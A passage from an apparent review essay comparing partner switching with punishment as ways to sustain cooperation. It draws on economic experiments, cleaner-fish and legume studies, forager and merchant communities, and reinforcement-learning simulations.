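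People can rarely leave everyone they deal with; someone may be free to change friends but not relatives. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, point out that earlier experiments compared networks in which all ties could change with networks in which none could. They put both kinds of tie in the same network and found that having some changeable ties increased cooperation even in the fixed ones. If the same holds for a supplier, having some customers who could leave would make him treat the others better. The experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that exit can protect people other than those who leave.

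It is less clear whom the possibility of exit affects. It might make selfish people cooperate for strategic reasons, or it might only help people who already want to cooperate find one another. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, first classified participants as selfish or prosocial (giving weight to other people's payoffs), then formed some networks entirely of one type and others with half of each. They expected the ability to change partners to increase cooperation only in networks with prosocial players, who attract and keep cooperative partners. As the title indicates, prosocial players did foster cooperation. On this account, a defector whose partners leave may behave no better afterwards, and leaving mainly benefits the cooperators who find each other.

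In *It pays to be nice*, Serdarevic, Strømland and Tjøtta compared the earnings of more and less cooperative people. They measured how cooperative each person was, then randomly assigned people to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with partners who were either chosen by mutual consent or matched at random. Without random assignment, higher earnings in the market with partner choice might reflect who had chosen to join it. Their conclusion, as given in the title, is that cooperation pays in such a market.

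### Leaving and punishing compared

The network experiments compare people who can leave with people who cannot, but comparing leaving with retaliation requires giving players both options. In *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016), Barclay and Raihani used a modified repeated prisoner's dilemma to measure cooperation and punishment both when players could choose their partners and when they could not. They predicted that people would punish more when they could not leave a bad partner, since someone who can move to a better partner has less reason to spend anything on improving the current one.

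Arai and colleagues later tested a similar prediction in the experiment with 1,039 American and Japanese participants. They told half of them in advance that they could change partners after two rounds, and the other half that they would keep the same partner. The prospect of changing partners made no difference to how much people paid to punish, even among those whose partner had just cheated them.

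Punishing does not seem to work better than withdrawing, either. Arai and colleagues cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players could punish a partner or withdraw for one round, and punishment produced no more cooperation than withdrawal. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, considered whether punishment fails in experiments because players are usually equally strong and can easily retaliate. They paired strong players with weak ones, but punishment still did not increase cooperation beyond the effect of having a cooperative partner.

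In a series of repeated games without partner choice, the option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings. Players could defect, or cooperate by giving up 1 unit so that the partner received 2 or 3. In some games they could also pay 1 unit to take 4 from the partner. The losses from punishment offset the gains from the extra cooperation. The players who earned the most tended not to punish, but this may partly reflect luck in partners, since players who meet many defectors earn less and have more occasions to punish.

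Leaving can be wasteful too. Experimenters gave pairs of players a joint project whose results depended partly on chance, so a bad outcome did not prove that the partner had held back. In every period, each player could contribute to the project or work alone. Players left too often because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave. When the experimenters made leaving harder, partnerships were more stable and players were therefore better off overall.

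This fits the models in which players sometimes defect by accident, where leavers do worse than players who overlook an accident. But here players can go wrong by expecting to be abandoned, as well as by misreading a partner's past behaviour. A player who expects this has less reason to stay, even with a partner she trusts, and if both players reason this way, an easy exit lets them end a good partnership although neither has cheated.

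### When punishment drives the partner away

Arai and colleagues also measured what happens to a relationship after a punishment. One player, the truster, started with 100 points and could send any number to the other, the responder. The points tripled on the way, and the responder decided what share to send back. The truster could then spend up to 50 points to fine the responder three times as much. Each participant played both roles once with the same partner. People in one of the two conditions could then ask for a new partner.

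A program simulated the partners. When it played the truster, it always sent 70 points, which became 210. If the participant returned less than half, the program fined them 60 points with a probability of one half. Because chance determined who was fined among participants who had behaved in the same way, the experiment can show the effect of the fine itself.

Of the 505 people who had the choice, 37.8 per cent wanted a new partner. Being fined multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.80 to 5.40), after adjustment for the partner's other behaviour and the participant's own. The odds are the number of people who switch for each person who stays, so tripling them does not triple the probability of leaving. Among people who had returned less than half, those who were fined were about 1.7 times as likely to want a new partner as those who were not. Only having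 a partner who returned just a fifth of the points had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 4.45.

Among the people who had returned 40 per cent, 73 per cent of those whom the program fined wanted a new partner, compared with 33 per cent of those it did not fine. They understandably felt wronged, because they had been fined for choosing the fairest option available. Returning 40 per cent left the truster with 114 points and the responder with 126, a difference of 12. Returning half would have given the truster 135 and the responder 105, a difference of 30. An exactly equal split required returning about 43 per cent, which was not an option.

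People who stayed in the game with a partner who had fined them also became less trusting and more punitive. When people who had been fined in the first round became trusters in the second, they risked 40 points on average, compared with 54 for those who had not been fined. The people who had been fined also spent about twice as much on fines of their own, 12 points instead of 6.5.

The more people spent on fining their partner, the more likely they were to want a different one. Each additional point raised the odds of leaving by about 2 per cent, so the maximum fine of 50 points would correspond to odds about 2.7 times as high. Krasnow and colleagues, by contrast, found that people tend to cooperate again with a defector they have punished, as if they had been bargaining with him. Players may use fines to negotiate when they expect to stay, but to retaliate before leaving when they can leave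 for free. But the people who imposed large fines may also have been the angriest, and anger could explain both the fine and the departure.

The experiment measured how much a fine damages a relationship but could not measure the fine's benefits. Nobody was the responder twice with the same partner, so the experiment could not show whether a fined person returned more the next time. Nobody met a new partner either, because the game ended after participants said whether they wanted one. Participants earned about $3 for 25 minutes whatever they did, and only imagined that their points were worth money.

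### Expecting others to have alternatives

The instructions about changing partners had no effect on punishment, but people's beliefs about their own surroundings did. Arai and colleagues asked participants how easily the people around them could form new relationships and leave unsatisfying ones, which psychologists call *relational mobility*. Those who thought others had many alternatives punished less. They also returned more, except for Americans who knew that they would keep the same partner throughout. This supports the idea that people treat partners better, and punish them more cautiously, when they suspect that the partner could easily leave.

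The comparison between the two countries fits less well. Americans see more relational mobility around them than Japanese people do on average, so they should have been more generous. But among participants who were responders first, 33 per cent of Americans and 24 per cent of Japanese returned 30 per cent or less, while 13 per cent of Americans and 30 per cent of Japanese returned 60 per cent or more. Americans also spent more on fines when relational mobility and other factors were held constant. Other differences between the countries evidently outweigh this one. Participants also answered the questions about relational mobility after playing, so the way a partner had just treated them could have affected their answers.

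Once people had experience of a particular partner, their general beliefs mattered little. Their partner's behavior in the first round predicted how people behaved in the second, but relational mobility mostly did not.

### How punishers look to others

A fine may also affect how people who were not involved see the punisher. The wholesaler's other suppliers might see her as somebody who defends herself, or as somebody to avoid. Arai and colleagues review several experiments in which participants watched potential partners and then chose among them. Participants were generally less willing to give to punishers than to non-punishers. In some experiments they preferred to have a punisher decide how much to give them, but other experiments did not confirm this. People who rewarded good behaviour had better reputations than people who punished bad behaviour. In another experiment, participants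 trusted punishers less than non-punishers, and the punishers were in fact less trustworthy.

The third study in *Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice*, Arai's dissertation, tested whether a reputation for punishing harms a reputation for cooperating. The companion study to the experiment on fines compared people who punished a cheater with people who only stopped cooperating with one. Those who withdrew had better reputations than those who punished, but observers regarded both as difficult to exploit. So someone can discourage future cheaters by withdrawing cooperation instead of punishing, and do less harm to her chances of cooperating with others.

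Fining someone on behalf of a stranger might make a better impression, because it suggests concern for others. If so, people competing for partners should punish more. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) tested this in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, which also included a version in which players could help the victim instead. They found no such competition among punishers.

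The idea of competitive altruism predicts that people will give more when observers can choose among them. Barclay and Willer (2007) studied this prediction in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. Because people who are watched may give more simply to avoid looking bad, a test has to compare people whom an observer may choose with people whose partner is already fixed or assigned at random. Arai and colleagues cite several experiments that made this comparison, and in them people gave more when they could be chosen.

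These results support the models of competitive altruism, but not their prediction that the competition can leave everyone worse off. Partners do not always compete on generosity. More recent experiments suggest that people choose partners by wealth or generosity, depending on which varies more among the candidates. If all the candidates are equally generous, for example, it makes sense to choose the richest.

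### Accidents and intentions

In Martin and Cushman's dice experiment, luck seemed to matter more in decisions to punish than in decisions to leave. When responders could change the roller's earnings, choosing the fair die earned the roller about 60 cents more, and a fair result also earned the roller about 60 cents more, whichever die produced it.

Martin and Cushman argue that the urge to punish can be useful overall even if it doesn't suit every case. Punishing someone for a bad throw of the fair die, for example, seems pointless, since he had already chosen the best option and had nothing to learn. But a crude urge has an advantage over careful reasoning. If victims punished only when they expected it to do some good, an offender could protect himself by stubbornly refusing to change, which doesn't work against people who punish regardless.

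A wish to even out the money can be only part of the reason responders made deductions. An uneven result leaves the roller $4 ahead, and a deduction narrows the gap. But in an earlier experiment of this kind, people punished an uneven result more severely when the roller had some control over the dice than when the result was pure chance, although the gap was the same.

Leaving depends much less on luck, which gives honest partners some protection. If customers leave only when they think a supplier meant to cheat, a delayed shipment will not end the relationship. But responders in this experiment could see which die the roller had picked. In the joint project described above, players saw only the results and had to guess how hard their partner had tried. They left too often. People may care about intentions and still leave for the wrong reasons when intentions are hidden.

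The comparison has other weaknesses. All 117 participants were students in their late teens or early twenties, most of them women. The two conditions also differed in whether responders could be generous. In one, bonuses cost the responder nothing, and nine of the 31 people who could give them gave the roller the full $2 whatever happened. One explained that it made no difference to her, "so why not be generous". In the other, neither staying nor leaving gave the roller anything. Fines were also free for the responder, so the experiment provides little evidence about costly punishment.

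Martin and Cushman consider another possible explanation, besides fear of rejection, for why rollers behaved more fairly when the responder could leave. The fines and bonuses may have made rollers less fair, because a small financial incentive can displace people's own wish to be fair. In that case, rollers facing a possible departure were behaving as they would have without any incentive.

Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) include teaching in their definition of punishment. In the experiment by Arai and colleagues, some people paid to fine their partner and then asked for a new one. Their fines do not fit that definition well, because if the fine taught the old partner anything, the benefit would go to the next person paired with him.

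### What the laboratory cannot show

The stakes in these experiments are small, and no participant depended on a partner for a living. Outside the laboratory, a supplier who loses his main customer may have to dismiss workers, and a customer may tolerate a great deal from the only supplier who gives her credit. Higher stakes would make offenders more afraid of exclusion but also make victims more afraid of leaving, and experiments with such small payments cannot show which effect is stronger.

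Experimenters also supply the new partners. In the experiment by Arai and colleagues, participants could request one for free, and the program had an unlimited supply. Martin and Cushman had to find replacements among the people at the table. In four of 31 cases this was impossible, for example because only one responder in the group wanted to switch, so they told those participants they had switched and left them with the same partner. A wholesaler in that position would have had nobody else to buy from. In the models, whether leaving or retaliating does better depends largely on how hard it is to find a new partner, and most of these experiments set that difficulty at zero.

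Few experiments follow a defector long enough after his partner leaves to show whom he deals with next. In the games run by Wang and colleagues, he stayed among the same 24 people, who could look up his last five moves, and the game ended after 12 rounds. In the experiment by Arai and colleagues, there was no real defector, so nobody had to be his next partner. An experiment can therefore measure how the person who leaves fares, or how much the group cooperates, without showing most of what happens to strangers outside the group.

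Experiments also give participants few ways to respond, as Raihani and Bshary point out. Outside the laboratory, workers strike or slow down before they resign, couples argue before they separate, and businesses offer discounts to win back an unhappy customer. Bigoni and Camera found that students were more likely than workers to punish uncooperative behaviour, so experiments with students probably exaggerate how much other people would retaliate.

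Many explanations of why sorting helps assume that some people are consistently cooperative and others are not, but field data also cast doubt on this. Smith (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, followed hunter-gatherers who often moved between camps. Cooperative people did live with other cooperative people, but the best predictor of how much someone cooperated was how much their current campmates did. Smith considers this inconsistent with models in which stable cooperators choose one another and leave stable defectors behind. If people adapt this much to their campmates, they may start or stop cooperating depending on which camp they join.

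## Observations of animals and trading communities

Experimenters decide how hard it is to find a new partner in the laboratory, but on a coral reef this depends on how far a fish swims. Some fish can leave a bad partner, while others that use the same service cannot.

### How a cleaner fish cheats

Johnstone and Bshary based their model of biting cleaners loosely on the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small fish that holds a territory of a few cubic metres, known as a cleaning station. Clients go there to have their skin, gills and mouths cleaned. In a 2003 review, Bshary and Noë report that one cleaner may have more than 2,000 visits a day and eat about 1,200 parasites. But cleaners prefer the mucus that protects a client's skin, and eating it harms the client. When experimenters put an anaesthetised, parasite-free surgeonfish in a cleaner's tank, most cleaners scraped its skin and left the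 prawns also on offer. A client usually jolts when a cleaner bites it, so observers can count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat.

About 15 per cent of client species hunt fish of the cleaner's size. Cleaners hardly ever bite these clients, probably because a bitten predator might eat them. The other 85 per cent cannot cheat in return, so they cannot play tit-for-tat and can only swim away or attack.

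How clients respond to a cleaner that bites depends mostly on how many cleaning stations they can reach. *Visitors* have large ranges with several stations, and they usually leave. *Residents* have small ranges with only one station, and they usually chase the cleaner. This is the clearest natural comparison of exit with punishment, because both kinds of client deal with the same cleaners and suffer the same offence, but only visitors can go to another cleaner.

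### Leaving and chasing on the reef

Bshary and Schäffer (2002), in *Choosy reef fish select cleaner fish that provide high-quality service*, followed individual long-nosed parrotfish, a visitor species, for up to two hours each. The parrotfish returned to the same station for their next cleaning 65 per cent of the time after a visit without a bite, but only about 10 per cent of the time if the cleaner bit them.

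Residents chased the cleaner after more than 60 per cent of bites. Chasing ended the cleaning in 95 per cent of 195 cases, so the client lost service as well as energy. The client usually came back a few minutes later, and the cleaner then behaved much better. Across 36 client species, the median jolt rate was zero per 100 seconds on the visit after a chase, compared with about five on an average visit. A resident has a good reason to punish despite these losses, since it will return to the cleaner within the hour and receive the improved service itself.

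Field observations alone cannot show that the chase caused the improvement, because a cleaner that has just eaten mucus may be less hungry a few minutes later. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (2005), Bshary and Grutter therefore replaced the clients with plastic plates that an experimenter moved with a lever. Each plate held pieces of prawn, which represented mucus, and a flake mixture, which cleaners like less than prawn. Given a free choice, 24 cleaners took prawn for 91 per cent of their first seven bites.

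Bshary and Grutter then divided the cleaners into three groups of eight and gave each fish six training sessions. For one group, the plate moved away as soon as the cleaner ate prawn and returned a minute later. For another, it chased the cleaner around the tank for a second or two. The control group could eat whatever it liked. In a final test with a plate that did not react, the control group ate only prawn at first, while both trained groups ate significantly less prawn than they had before training.

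The two kinds of training overlapped. In both, the experimenter took the plate away for two hours after the second piece of prawn, so the cleaners that were chased also lost a meal. The fleeing plate always came back, unlike many visitors. Bshary and Grutter compared each group with its own earlier behaviour, not with the other group, so their results show that both responses can work but not which works better. The plate in the final test had the same colours as the training plates, so the cleaners may have learned to be more careful only with plates of that kind.

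Chasing and leaving seem to give client fish on the reef similar protection. Visitors jolt less often than residents on average, but Bshary and Noë found no significant difference between species of similar size. The comparison involved only a few dozen species, which differ in other ways too, so it does not prove that the two responses are equally effective. However, it is evidence against the simple prediction that clients without alternatives get worse treatment.

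When a visitor and a resident arrived at the same time, the cleaner served the visitor first in 65 of 66 cases. The visitor might otherwise leave, whereas the resident has to wait or come back. A resident can punish a bite, but it has no effective response to being kept waiting.

### What happens to the next client

A client that leaves protects itself from a second bite, but the cleaner is free to bite other clients. Those clients are often close enough to see the departure, however. According to Bshary and Noë, clients that had apparently watched a peaceful cleaning almost always invited the cleaner to inspect them, while those that had watched one end in conflict invited it only 15 per cent of the time. The cue is probably the client darting off or chasing the cleaner, which is easier to see than a jolt, so both exit and retaliation warn onlookers.

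Cleaners also behave better when watched by clients that can go elsewhere. In 15 of 16 client species, the client being cleaned jolted less when more visitors were nearby. With residents nearby, this happened in only 9 of 14 species, which could easily be chance. These figures were unpublished when Bshary and Noë reported them, but later laboratory tests are consistent with them. Science News' *Fishy Reputations* describes tests in which clients chose cleaners they had seen working attentively, and cleaners behaved best in front of an audience. Exit protects the next client here because that client can see it and go elsewhere too.

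The protection fails when clients cannot act on what they see. In some visitor species, fish arrive either alone or in large schools. Fish that came alone jolted about five times in 100 seconds, and fish in schools about 20 times. Differences between species cannot explain this difference, because the comparison is within species. Bshary and Noë suggest that members of a school stay as long as the school does, even if the cleaner cheats them.

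Pufferfish swim slowly and cannot get away easily. In *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, Bshary and Noë cite observations that one pufferfish species jolted in every encounter with an adult cleaner. Adult cleaners may be no better than parasites to these fish, which avoid them when they can.

A related wrasse, *Labroides bicolor*, comes close to the defect-and-run strategy of the models. It roams over a wide area instead of waiting at a station, causes more jolts, and has more scales in its stomach. It treats clients better in the core of its range, where it is likely to meet them again, than at the edges.

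Resident clients may discourage bluestreak cleaner wrasse from roaming. When researchers moved cleaners to new stations 200 to 400 metres away, residents fled from them in 16 per cent of encounters and chased them without provocation in 26 per cent. Bshary and Noë think the residents are demonstrating that they will punish. The newcomers did not bite these residents, and in about 80 per cent of encounters they only massaged the client with their fins, which calms it but gives the cleaner nothing to eat. Visitors treated the newcomers normally from the start. In models where partners can separate, a trust-building phase is necessary because players can leave, but on the reef only the residents, which cannot leave, go through one.

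### When cleaners are scarce

If clients' ability to leave discourages cleaners from biting them, cleaners should bite more when clients have fewer alternatives, as market theory predicts. Researchers tested this by removing about half of the cleaners from a reef. The remaining cleaners had more visitors to choose from, and visitors made up a larger share of their encounters, but clients did not jolt more often, which would have indicated more biting.

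Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*. A cleaner with many clients is well fed, so extra mucus is worth less to it, while a bite may still make the client flee or attack. In three experiments with live clients, cleaners that had just eaten caused fewer jolts than hungry ones. In tests with plates, well-fed cleaners also ate more of the food they liked less, but only when the temptation to eat the other food was weak. Clients can still suffer when cleaners are scarce. The remaining cleaners do not work longer hours, so each client gets less cleaning, and fish at stations that had lost their cleaners showed signs of anaemia.

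The relationship also differs between oceans, and leaving seems to matter as a sanction only where the partner has a reason to cheat. Caribbean cleaning gobies prefer parasites to mucus, so their clients have less to guard against, and according to Bshary and Noë these clients neither chase a goby nor switch cleaners after a jolt. Soares, Cardoso and colleagues found that parrotfish chose among cleaners in the Indo-Pacific but not in the Caribbean. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* (2019) reports no sign that this Caribbean cleaner adjusts its service strategically.

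The number of clients at a cleaning station is an imperfect measure of its quality. Dunkley, Whittey and colleagues (2023), in *The presence of territorial damselfish predicts choosy client species richness*, found that the variety of clients depended partly on damselfish that lived nearby and took no part in the cleaning. An observer who counted only clients and cleaners could mistake the damselfish's influence for the clients' response to the quality of the cleaning.

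### Legumes and their bacteria

Soybeans and other legumes can respond to a bad partner even though they have no brain. Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, small swellings on the plants' roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugars and oxygen. Since many bacteria share one plant, a strain that took the sugar but provided no nitrogen could live off the work of the others.

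In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) made normally cooperative bacteria act as free-riders by replacing the air around some roots with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to convert. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system, and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that provided no nitrogen reproduced only about half as much as the others. The plant seemed to supply their nodules with less oxygen. Because all the bacteria belonged to one strain, inherited differences between cooperators and cheats could not explain the result.

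Biologists disagree about what to call this. Kiers and colleagues call it "sanctions", Bshary and Grutter call it "passive partner choice", and Hammerstein and Noë regard it as a form of partner choice in which a large organism eliminates unproductive partners.

Both descriptions are partly right. The plant has many nodules and can favour the better ones, much as a wholesaler can move orders to better suppliers. Cutting off a poor nodule also saves the plant resources, whereas a punisher has to give something up. But the bacteria cannot leave the nodule to find another host while the plant is starving them. The plant keeps its partner and lowers that partner's payoff, as retaliation does.

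That difference matters to the next plant. If a field contains equal numbers of cooperative and uncooperative bacteria, and each uncooperative one leaves half as many descendants, the uncooperative share falls from a half to a third in one generation, other things being equal. A wholesaler who moves her orders elsewhere does not limit her old supplier in this way. However, the experiment did not test this long-term effect. A plant that cuts off a whole nodule also cannot separate the cooperative bacteria in it from the uncooperative ones.

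The Hawaiian bobtail squid evicts its partners, glowing bacteria whose light hides its silhouette from predators below. Hammerstein and Noë report that it pushes out 90 to 95 per cent of them every day, and also removes those that do not glow, by a process biologists do not yet fully understand.

### Animal cooperation without visible partner choice

Most of the good examples of partner choice involve mates or partners of different species. The evidence is much weaker when animals of one species work together. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, if chimpanzees or wolves competed to be chosen for a hunt, biologists would expect the hunters to share meat willingly and give more to those who had done more of the work, so that good hunters would join them again. Nobody has documented this kind of sharing in animals that hunt in groups. The available evidence fits a simpler account, in which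 each animal does whatever benefits it most at the time.

Evidence for partner choice may be lacking partly because it is hard to demonstrate. A chimpanzee that hunts with the same companion every week may prefer him, or may only live near him. But the evidence for retaliation within species is no better. Hammerstein and Noë list baboons, vampire bats, vervet monkeys and egg-trading fish as cases that once seemed to show reciprocity but later came into doubt. Noë dates the first convincing example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in animals to 2008.

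### Do small-scale societies punish?

Laboratory experiments in which people paid to fine free-riders led some researchers to propose that costly punishment sustained human cooperation long before courts or police existed. Two reviews compared this idea with anthropological records. Baumard (2010), in *Has punishment played a role in the evolution of cooperation?*, concluded that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats and instead avoid them and turn to other partners. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?*, found no evidence that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through costly punishment. He accepts that the experiments reveal a real willingness to punish, but disputes the claim that this willingness holds communities together outside the laboratory.

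People in these societies respond to offenders by gossiping about them, ridiculing them, no longer sharing with them, and sometimes making them leave. These responses involve little effort or risk, especially when many people take part. Families in a mobile band can also move to another camp.

Turnbull's *The Forest People* (1961) describes a well-known case among the Mbuti of the Congo, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of the others to catch the animals first. Back in camp, people insulted him and refused him a seat. When he protested that he was a chief with his own band, one of them told him to go and be chief somewhere else. Cephu's band was only a few families, too few to hunt well with nets. He apologised, and the others took his meat.

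The threat of expulsion worked without anyone carrying it out, because Cephu could not manage alone. It also got the others their meat back, which leaving him would not have done. The insults and the confiscation were also a kind of punishment, though imposing them demanded little of any one person.

Some punishment in such societies is severe. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) collected cases in which foragers killed a persistent bully. They sometimes left the killing to the bully's own relatives, which reduced the risk of a feud.

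*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) makes the strongest case against Guala and Baumard. Mathew and Boyd studied 88 cattle raids by the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central government. Several hundred men might take part in a raid, most of them neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each risked his life, while the benefits went to a much larger group. Some men deserted or held back out of fear, and their communities punished them with beatings and fines.

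Avoidance would be a poor remedy here, as in the earlier example of street lighting. Even if his neighbours refuse to lend him a goat, a deserter still benefits when a successful raid makes the whole area safer.

The Turkana case shows that people in societies without a state sometimes punish free-riders physically. It is weaker evidence against Guala's narrower argument, which is mainly against uncoordinated punishment of the kind that laboratory games allow, where each person decides privately whether to pay to fine someone. Among the Turkana, the punishment followed agreement in the community, and men of the offender's own age group carried it out together, so no one had to act or face revenge alone.

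Researchers cannot easily tell from field reports how much punishment matters, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. If everybody expects a beating for desertion, few men desert and an anthropologist sees few beatings. The same is true of expulsion. A visitor to Cephu's camp in a quiet year would have seen people hunting together and might have concluded that no sanction was necessary.

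### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, traded across the Mediterranean and often relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods. An agent could keep some of the money and blame low prices or damaged cargo. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the merchants prevented this by forming a coalition. Members hired only other members, passed on news of cheating in their letters, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them until he paid compensation.

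Greif's theory explains why a merchant who had not been cheated would join the boycott. Suppose an agent has one chance to steal 100, and an honest agent can expect ten more years of work with one member or another. Paying him 10 a year more than he could earn elsewhere is then enough to keep him honest. A known cheat can't expect work from the other members, so a merchant who needs an agent for only two years would have to pay the cheat an extra 50 a year to make honesty worthwhile. The merchant therefore avoids the cheat to save money, even if he has no wish to punish him. This partly solves the free-rider problem that affects other kinds of sanction.

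An agent who cheated could lose his own goods as well as his wages. Members served as each other's agents, so he probably had goods in other members' hands, and in Greif's account they could cheat him without being boycotted for it.

One of Greif's main examples is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem. Around 1055, traders heard an accusation that he had embezzled a merchant's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him. If Greif's reading is right, the victim's complaint protected people the victim may never have met, even though no court had heard the accusation.

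Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) rejected this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*. They reexamined Greif's examples and argued that none showed a coalition at work. In their view, the merchants used courts to enforce agreements, and reputation worked alongside the law instead of replacing it. Greif replied that year in *The Maghribi traders: a reappraisal?* with counts from the surviving documents. He argued that courts had only a marginal role in disputes with overseas agents, and that many of the legal cases his critics cited were about other matters, such as the estates of dead merchants.

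Much of the disagreement is about what a few letters can prove. If three merchants drop an agent after hearing a complaint, they may be obeying a rule that binds the whole group, or each may have decided separately that the agent was a bad risk. The letters would look the same in either case, but only a group rule would guarantee that the next merchant was protected too.

The documents come from the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo, where people left worn-out papers. They are far richer than most medieval business records, but nobody selected them to represent all disputes. Records of cases that went to a Muslim court, for example, could have been kept elsewhere. We also cannot tell from the number of lawsuits how many agents stayed honest because they feared being sued. The evidence supports the view that news about agents travelled and affected who got work. Scholars still dispute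 whether a boycott by the whole group kept the trade going.

### The diamond trade

The rules of exclusion are much easier to identify in the New York diamond trade, because the dealers wrote them down. Diamonds are valuable and easy to hide, and dealers often hand them over on credit after an oral agreement. Bernstein studied how members of the city's Diamond Dealers Club enforced such agreements without going to court in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992).

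Members agree to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, and the club can punish anyone who sues in an ordinary court instead. The parties must first try to settle, and most disputes end there. If they can't agree, arbitrators who know the trade hear both sides and can order payment, impose a fine, or suspend or expel a member. The club keeps the decision secret if the loser pays. Otherwise, it displays his picture and name in its trading hall and informs affiliated diamond exchanges in other countries.

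Several problems that weaken exclusion in the models are smaller here. Victims have a reason to report because a complaint may win them compensation. Arbitration comes before exclusion, so dealers do not have to act on unexamined accusations. Because membership is limited, everyone knows whom the boycott covers, and an expelled dealer has difficulty returning under another name. News also travels fast enough that it can reach other exchanges before he does. Greif describes the Maghribi merchants as also having a limited membership and a steady exchange of news, but their letters travelled only as fast as ships and caravans.

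Secrecy leaves later partners less protected, because a dealer who cheats, loses his case and pays can go on trading, and his next partner may never hear about it. The club accepts this risk to give offenders a reason to compensate their victims. Arbitration may still deter cheating if the arbitrators usually take away more than the offender gained. But if victims often fail to complain, or cannot prove what happened, a dealer could treat an occasional payment as a business expense.

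Bernstein's study shows how the club works, but not how much of the dealers' honesty is due to the club. Many dealers belonged to Orthodox Jewish families who also knew each other outside work, so a dishonest dealer risked his standing in his neighbourhood and his children's prospects. State courts could also enforce an arbitrator's award. To separate these influences, one would need a similar market that had such a club or such family ties, but not both.

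## Simulations with learning agents and language models

Researchers can make this kind of comparison in a simulation by running the same market twice and changing only one rule. They have done so with two kinds of software agent. Some learn by trial and error, repeating whatever earned them the most. Others are *large language models*, programs trained on huge amounts of text, which read a description of a game and reply with a move.

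### Agents that learn by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought high rewards. Selfish agents that learn this way in a prisoner's dilemma with random partners end up defecting. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi showed in 2020 that such agents can learn to cooperate if they can select their partners. In 2024, Leung and Turrini had agents learn when to stay with a partner as well as when to cooperate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) reports that agents free to learn their own rule have tended to arrive at out-for-tat, because it protects them from exploitation.

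Most of this evidence came from simulations, but Russell and colleagues worked out mathematically when learning should favour cooperation. Their payoffs are those of the donation game with c added to every outcome, which doesn't change how the outcomes compare. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it uses with every partner and adjusts after each episode of a fixed number of rounds. The researchers impose the rule for keeping partners. Under out-for-tat, an agent stays with its partner only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise it gets a new partner, drawn at random from the whole population.

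Suppose an episode lasts two rounds and cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c in each. Cooperating in the first round gives the agent a chance to keep a good partner for the second, and the value of that chance depends on how much partners differ. If every agent cooperates half the time, a partner who has just cooperated is no more likely to cooperate again than a stranger is. But if half the agents always cooperate and half never do, a partner who has just cooperated is certain to do so again. In that second population, an agent that defects in the first round gets a random partner for the second, who cooperates with probability 0.5. An agent that cooperates has an even chance of meeting a cooperator, whom it keeps, and otherwise draws a new partner at random, so its second partner cooperates with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

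The difference between these probabilities, 0.25, is the variance of cooperation rates in this population. Russell and colleagues show that the two are equal in any population, so learning favours cooperation when

b × variance > 2c.

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so b must exceed 8c. The paper requires only that b exceed 4c, which is too weak. For example, b = 6 and c = 1 meet the paper's condition, but the gain is at most 1.5 and the loss is 2. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in the earlier examples, agents could never learn to cooperate from two-round episodes. If cooperation rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is only 1/12, and b must exceed 24c.

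Longer episodes make cooperation easier to learn, because an agent benefits from a good partner for more rounds. With three rounds and the same half-and-half population, the threshold falls to about 6c for an agent that hardly ever cooperates and about 4c for one that nearly always cooperates.

### Leaving a cooperator or being stuck with a defector

Russell and colleagues also studied the reverse of out-for-tat, in which a pair stays together only if both have just defected. Over two rounds, this rule encourages cooperation exactly as much as out-for-tat does. In the half-and-half population, an agent that cooperates first always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5. An agent that defects first has an even chance of staying with another defector, which lowers the probability that its second-round partner cooperates to 0.25. Retaliators in the models of exit similarly keep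 a defector with a partner who gives him nothing.

When pairs always stayed together, or always separated, the agents learned to defect. An agent with one fixed probability of cooperating cannot respond differently to cooperation and defection, so it cannot play tit-for-tat. The failure of permanent pairs is therefore not evidence against retaliation. The result shows that selfish agents can learn to cooperate under the threat of losing a partner, but not that this threat works better than retaliation.

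The model also omits how abandoned defectors affect the supply of partners. It draws new partners from the whole population, including agents who would already be in a relationship, so defectors do not accumulate among the available partners as they do in a matching pool.

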